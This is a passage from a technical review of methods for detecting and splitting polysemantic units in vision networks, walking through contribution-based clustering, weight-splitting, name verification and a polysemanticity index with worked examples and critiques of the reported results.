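Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the activation of unit i and Aₖ is the activation of the unit under study. If that unit takes a weighted sum of the layer below, the derivative is simply the weight while the unit is active. Rᵢ is then the weight times the activation, and a lower unit with a weight of zero drops out of the comparison.

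The two invented units from the discussion of cats and cars show what this adds. The parts unit adds up inputs from the lower units for eyes, whiskers, windscreens and bumpers, while the round-shape unit responds only to round shapes. A cat's face activates the lower units for eyes, whiskers and round shapes, and the front of a car activates those for windscreens, bumpers and round shapes. The table gives the cosine similarity of the two images, calculated first from the lower units' activations and then from their contributions.

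| Unit | Similarity of activations | Similarity of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Parts unit | 0.33 | 0 |
| Round-shape unit | 0.33 | 1 |

The activations lead to the same answer for both units because they don't depend on either unit's weights. Grouping images by appearance doesn't depend on those weights either, whether a person or another network judges the appearance. It can show that cats and cars look different, but only the contributions can show whether the unit responds to them for different reasons. The same calculation for CaffeNet's "something underwater" unit would show whether turtles and trucks excite it through the same conv5 channels.

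But a different cause doesn't always mean a different concept. GoogLeNet detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways, so they would form two groups. Two concepts could also fall into one group if a lower unit is itself polysemantic, since both could then make the same contribution. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that future work trace the causes through more layers, which might help.

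They tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers, using the 100 top-activating images for each unit. K-means always made two groups in the main experiments. One ResNet-50 unit's images were split into lipsticks and boars, which share no obvious meaning. Another unit's images were split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, which are more closely related. The method also makes two groups for a unit that responds only to lines, so someone still has to judge whether the split means anything.

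To evaluate the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and compared the crops using CLIP. Grouping by contributions separated the crops better than grouping by activations, and almost as well as grouping the crops by their codes in DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The same pattern held with three to five groups.

The evaluation uses CLIP, which also compares images by appearance. If a unit responds to round shapes, cats and cars belong in one group, but this measure rewards separating them. The good scores show that grouping images by what causes the unit to respond often gives similar results to grouping them by appearance. The evaluation doesn't test the cases where the results differ, which are the main reason for using contributions.

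Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applied nearly the same calculation to GPT2-small, a language model. He multiplied each unit's weights by its inputs and merged groups of text examples up to a cosine distance of 0.5. Including the weights reduced the median distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. These figures don't prove that the groups are more meaningful, because distance is measured in a different space when the weights are included.

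Foote also chose his examples differently, keeping the first 100 he found with at least 75% of the unit's maximum activation rather than the 100 strongest. For one unit, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. Nine examples drawn at random from these would include none of the second behaviour about 84% of the time.

### Splitting a unit into parts that add up

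PURE assigns each new image to one of a unit's groups but leaves the network unchanged. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) propose a method that replaces the unit with several parts, each with its own weights. The outputs of these parts add up to the original activation.

Their main experiments used a DINOv2 vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and keeps a separate code, called a token, for each. The researchers sampled two tokens from every ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in total, and took the 400,000 that activated a unit most. That is about 15% of the sample, a far larger share than in the studies that use 100 images.

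For each token, they multiplied each of the unit's weights by the corresponding input, as Foote did, and scaled the resulting list of contributions to length 1. They grouped these lists with HDBSCAN, which finds densely packed points and leaves out isolated ones. They represented each group by a weighted average of its members' contributions, again scaled to length 1.

The next step divides the original weights among the groups. Suppose a unit has groups for cats, cars and boats, and receives input from four lower units. The representative lists might be as follows (all the numbers are invented).

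| Lower unit | Cats | Cars | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| metal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| brightness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A group wins a lower unit if its value, multiplied by a margin ρ between 0 and 1, is still larger than every other group's value. If no single group wins, the method tests the top two together, using the smaller of their values, and then larger sets. The winners share the weight equally. If no set wins, all the groups share it.

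With ρ = 0.5, cats win fur because 0.45 is greater than 0.1. Cars don't win metal alone, since 0.45 is less than the 0.6 for boats. Cars and boats win it together because half of 0.6, or 0.3, is greater than the 0.1 for cats. Boats win water, and brightness has no winner.

| Lower unit | Original weight | Cat part | Car part | Boat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| metal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
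| water | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| brightness | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A photograph of a cat might have activations of 2 for fur, 1 for brightness and 0 for the others. The original unit gives 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11. The cat part gives 9 and the other two parts give 1 each, which also totals 11. For a photograph of a boat, with activations of 2 for metal, 2 for water and 1 for brightness, the original unit gives 13. The cat part gives 1, the car part 3 and the boat part 9. The original unit responds strongly to both photographs, and the part with the highest value shows whether it is responding to a cat or a boat.

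The totals match for every possible image because each row of the second table adds up to the original weight, and the unit's constant term is divided in a similar way. Later layers receive the same total as before, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. However, even a random division of the weights would have this property, so the exact match is no evidence that the groups are right.

Bağcı and colleagues therefore tested how coherent the parts were by measuring the average similarity of the 100 top images, on a scale up to 100. The original units scored 36.2, and the parts scored 64.9 when there were about eight times as many parts as original units. Random divisions scored substantially lower than the parts. They also tested sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer as a larger set of features with few active at once. The best sparse autoencoder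 scored 56.9, but it reproduced the layer only approximately, which reduced classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%.

Another test used a single concept to predict each part's activation on new images. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the original units, but most of the variation in a typical part's activation remained unexplained. Its behaviour may therefore be less uniform than its top images suggest.

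Results for a convolutional network were less convincing. For ConvNeXt V2, the coherence score rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.182 to 0.185. Sparse autoencoders did better on correlation, reaching up to 0.33. The ConvNeXt V2 results matter more here than the main results for DINOv2 because the units discussed so far come mostly from convolutional classifiers.

Changing the parts does affect a model's output. In a captioning model, the researchers found the parts that supported the answer "yes" to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" Zeroing the parts that made up 80% of the total positive contribution removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. Doing the same with whole units removed the object from only 15% of captions and kept 79% of the other objects. This is good evidence that the parts allow more precise changes,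 although it doesn't show that each part represents a single concept.

The method splits each unit separately, so parts of different units can represent the same concept. The total number of parts is therefore not a count of the layer's features, and evidence for superposition would require such a count.

### Naming the groups and testing the names

None of these methods requires naming the groups, but names make it possible to test a group on new images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called SIEVE, and applied it to the second-to-last layer of ResNet classifiers and a vision transformer.

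The method first discards units with no distinctive response, which are those whose ratio of 99th-percentile to median activation is too low. For each remaining unit, it crops the top 20 images to the region where the activation is highest and groups the crops by appearance. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, determines the number of groups. CLIP then picks the two names from a fixed list that best fit each group.

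An image generator makes new pictures for each name, and the researchers measure how consistently these pictures activate the unit. Unit 162 in ResNet-18 received the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures generated from the first name had an activation rate of 0.98, while those from the second had a rate of 0.26, so the method rejects the second name. Someone who saw only the original photographs would have had good reason to accept both.

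For ResNet-50, SIEVE's names had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for names from *CLIP-Dissect*. This comparison probably favours SIEVE, because SIEVE uses the same rate to reject bad names. The two methods were practically equal on a separate test in the last layer, where the class labels provide the correct names. SIEVE scored 0.791 for similarity to those names, as measured by CLIP, and the best version of *CLIP-Dissect* scored 0.794.

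The generated pictures are still evidence that the unit responds strongly to each named concept. Two confirmed names from different groups would establish the first premise of a claim that the unit is polysemantic. They would not rule out that the unit responds to a visual cue common to both sets of pictures, because a generated picture of a curly-coated dog also contains eyes, a nose and a background. A name can also pass the test despite being too narrow, as "red pepper" would for a unit that responds to peppers of every colour.

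### An index of polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar turn the groups into a single number for each unit, the Polysemanticity Index. They study channels in the last two stages of ResNet-50 (layer3 and layer4), using 50 top-activating patches per channel from a smaller version of ImageNet. They use k-means to divide the patches' CLIP codes into two, three, four and five groups, then calculate the index from the division with the highest silhouette score.

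The index is the product of three scores. The first, S, is the silhouette score. The second, Q, measures how closely the groups match the class labels of the source images. The third, D, measures how clearly CLIP can name each group. To allow for chance, the method recalculates each score on 20 randomized versions of the data and converts it as follows:

Ŝ = σ((S − μ) / (s + ε))

μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the randomized scores, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a unit with all three scores at chance level has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125.

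The randomization for S doesn't work as described. It applies the same random rotation to all of a unit's CLIP codes, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The silhouette score depends only on those distances, so any division into groups scores the same before and after the rotation. μ therefore equals S and s is zero, so Ŝ is 0.5 for every unit, however clear its groups are.

Gupta and Kumar note that rotations preserve distances, but later write that the rotations destroy the geometric structure. They also report that Ŝ distinguishes real units in layer4 from the randomized baseline perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real unit scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline one, with ties counting as half. If every score were 0.5, the AUROC would also be 0.5. K-means can give slightly different groups each time, but that doesn't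 explain why real units would consistently score higher. The calculation behind the published figure must therefore differ from the description. A valid baseline would have to change the distances, for instance by drawing random points from a single cloud with the same overall spread.

The main result for the complete index is also unclear, because its AUROC for layer4 is 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table. The higher figure fits the value of about 0.99 in the paper's introduction, but it includes the questionable Ŝ. The other two scores alone reach 0.934 and 0.874, so the data probably have some structure beyond chance.

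That structure need not be polysemantic. If a unit responds to dogs and its groups correspond to breeds, the groups match the class labels well and Q is high. The problem with D is that it never compares one group with another. For each group, it subtracts CLIP's similarity for the second-best name from that for the best name, then averages these differences across groups. Two groups that both match "dog" at 0.30 and "wolf" at 0.25 therefore get the same D as a group of dogs and a group of trucks whose best names also lead by 0.05.

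The rankings are also unstable. When 40 patches are used instead of 50, the new ranking of units correlates only 0.42 with the original, and changing CLIP's text encoder gives D scores that correlate about 0.21 with the originals. Gupta and Kumar report much higher index values in layer4 than in layer3 and conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. This may be true, but layer4 patches are larger and more likely to show a whole object, which could make the groups easier to name and to match to class labels.

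In an experiment on ten layer4 units with high index values, the researchers replaced the patch that most excited each unit and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range. A patch from the unit's other group or from an unrelated unit's images lowered it. Putting a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image had almost no effect on the activation at the original position.

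Gupta and Kumar take this as confirmation that the groups are causally relevant. The result does show that the difference between groups affects the unit's activation, but the drop for the other group is odd if the unit responds to two concepts. Patches from both groups are among its 50 strongest, so swapping one for the other should keep the activation high. The new patch may clash with its surroundings, or the second group may depend on context outside the patch. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and until another experiment does, the result is weak evidence that either concept is enough by itself to activate the unit strongly.

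### What decides the number of groups

The methods differ enough that their counts aren't comparable.

| Study | Examples per unit | Basis for similarity | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Mahony and colleagues | 100 images | activations in the same layer | distance threshold of 15, with small groups removed |
| Dreyer and colleagues | 100 images | contributions from the layer below | fixed at 2 |
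| Foote | up to 100 texts | inputs times weights | cosine distance threshold of 0.5 |
| Gupta and Kumar | 50 patches | CLIP codes | highest silhouette score for 2 to 5 groups |
| Ji and colleagues | 20 cropped images | features of the crops | highest silhouette score |
| Bağcı and colleagues | 400,000 tokens in the main setting | inputs times weights | HDBSCAN with a minimum group size |

The right distance threshold depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations in a layer doubled, a threshold of 15 would give more groups, so O'Mahony and colleagues recommend adjusting it for each layer. Cosine distance avoids this problem because it ignores the length of the codes, but a threshold of 0.5 is still a choice about how different two examples must be to be grouped separately.

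The silhouette score can count the same images as one group or two depending on what else excites the unit, although it appears more objective because it has no threshold. In an invented example, a unit responds equally often to red apples, green apples and sports. Images of the same type are 0.1 apart, red and green apples are 1 apart, and both are 10 from sports. Three groups score 0.93 on average, while two groups, with all the apples together, score 0.96, so the rule chooses two. If the unit responded only to apples, separating red from green would score 0.9, and the rule would split the apples into two groups.

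The silhouette score is undefined for a single group, so choosing the number of groups with the highest score always gives at least two, even for a unit that responds to only one concept. Gupta and Kumar found that two or three groups fit most high-scoring units best, but they tried only two or more groups.

Bağcı and colleagues show one unit that they leave whole because HDBSCAN found only a single group. Their statement that the algorithm infers the number of groups from the data is only partly true, because they adjusted the minimum group size or the number of tokens to get about as many parts as the autoencoders had features. With a minimum group size of 1,000 among 400,000 tokens, a type that makes up less than 0.25% of them can't form a group. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means made the groups less coherent but slightly improved the predictions of activations, so neither algorithm is clearly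 better.

### How common polysemantic units are

Because of these choices, any estimate of how many units are polysemantic is uncertain. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the units they analysed, but their count includes related groups such as divers and coral. In one setting, Bağcı and colleagues split 673 of the 768 units in a DINOv2 layer (88%) into more than one dense group of contributions, but many of those groups could be facets of one concept.

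Estimates based on human judgement are lower, at least for the strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, report that Mu and Andreas (2020) found unrelated concepts in 31% of units at the highest activations. Network Dissection matches each unit with a single labelled concept, and both teams extend it by using a short logical formula of concepts, such as "street OR bridge".

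La Rosa and colleagues used k-means to divide each unit's activation values into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found the best formula of up to three concepts for each range. They inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and considered a unit polysemantic unless the concepts in all five ranges were related. By this standard, about 85% of the units were polysemantic. They warn that the judgement is subjective and the figures are only an indication.

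Five ranges give a unit five chances to show unrelated concepts, so the increase from 31% to 85% doesn't mean that weaker responses are more mixed than strong ones. If each range had an independent 31% chance of being mixed, about 84% of units (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one mixed range. The close match with 85% is partly a coincidence, because a real unit's ranges are not independent and concepts can also differ between ranges. But the calculation shows how much the wider criterion can raise the figure by itself.

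Some of the weak responses also have little meaning. In ResNet18, the lowest range of responses had a default formula such as "black OR blue OR grey" for 93% of units, and the second-lowest range had one for 37%. Untrained networks also gave such formulas. If La Rosa and colleagues had counted every default formula as an unrelated concept, at most about 7% of units could have passed, but about 15% did. They must have disregarded or excused the default formulas for at least some units, but they don't explain what rule they used.

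The two ranges above these are more informative because default formulas were almost absent there. Some units kept the same subject throughout, such as unit 455, which responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Unit 368 instead responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so its top images alone could easily have suggested a single concept. Weaker activations often came from the area around an object, while the strongest came from the object itself. A label such as "sky" in a lower range may therefore describe the surroundings of whatever activates the unit most, rather than a second concept.
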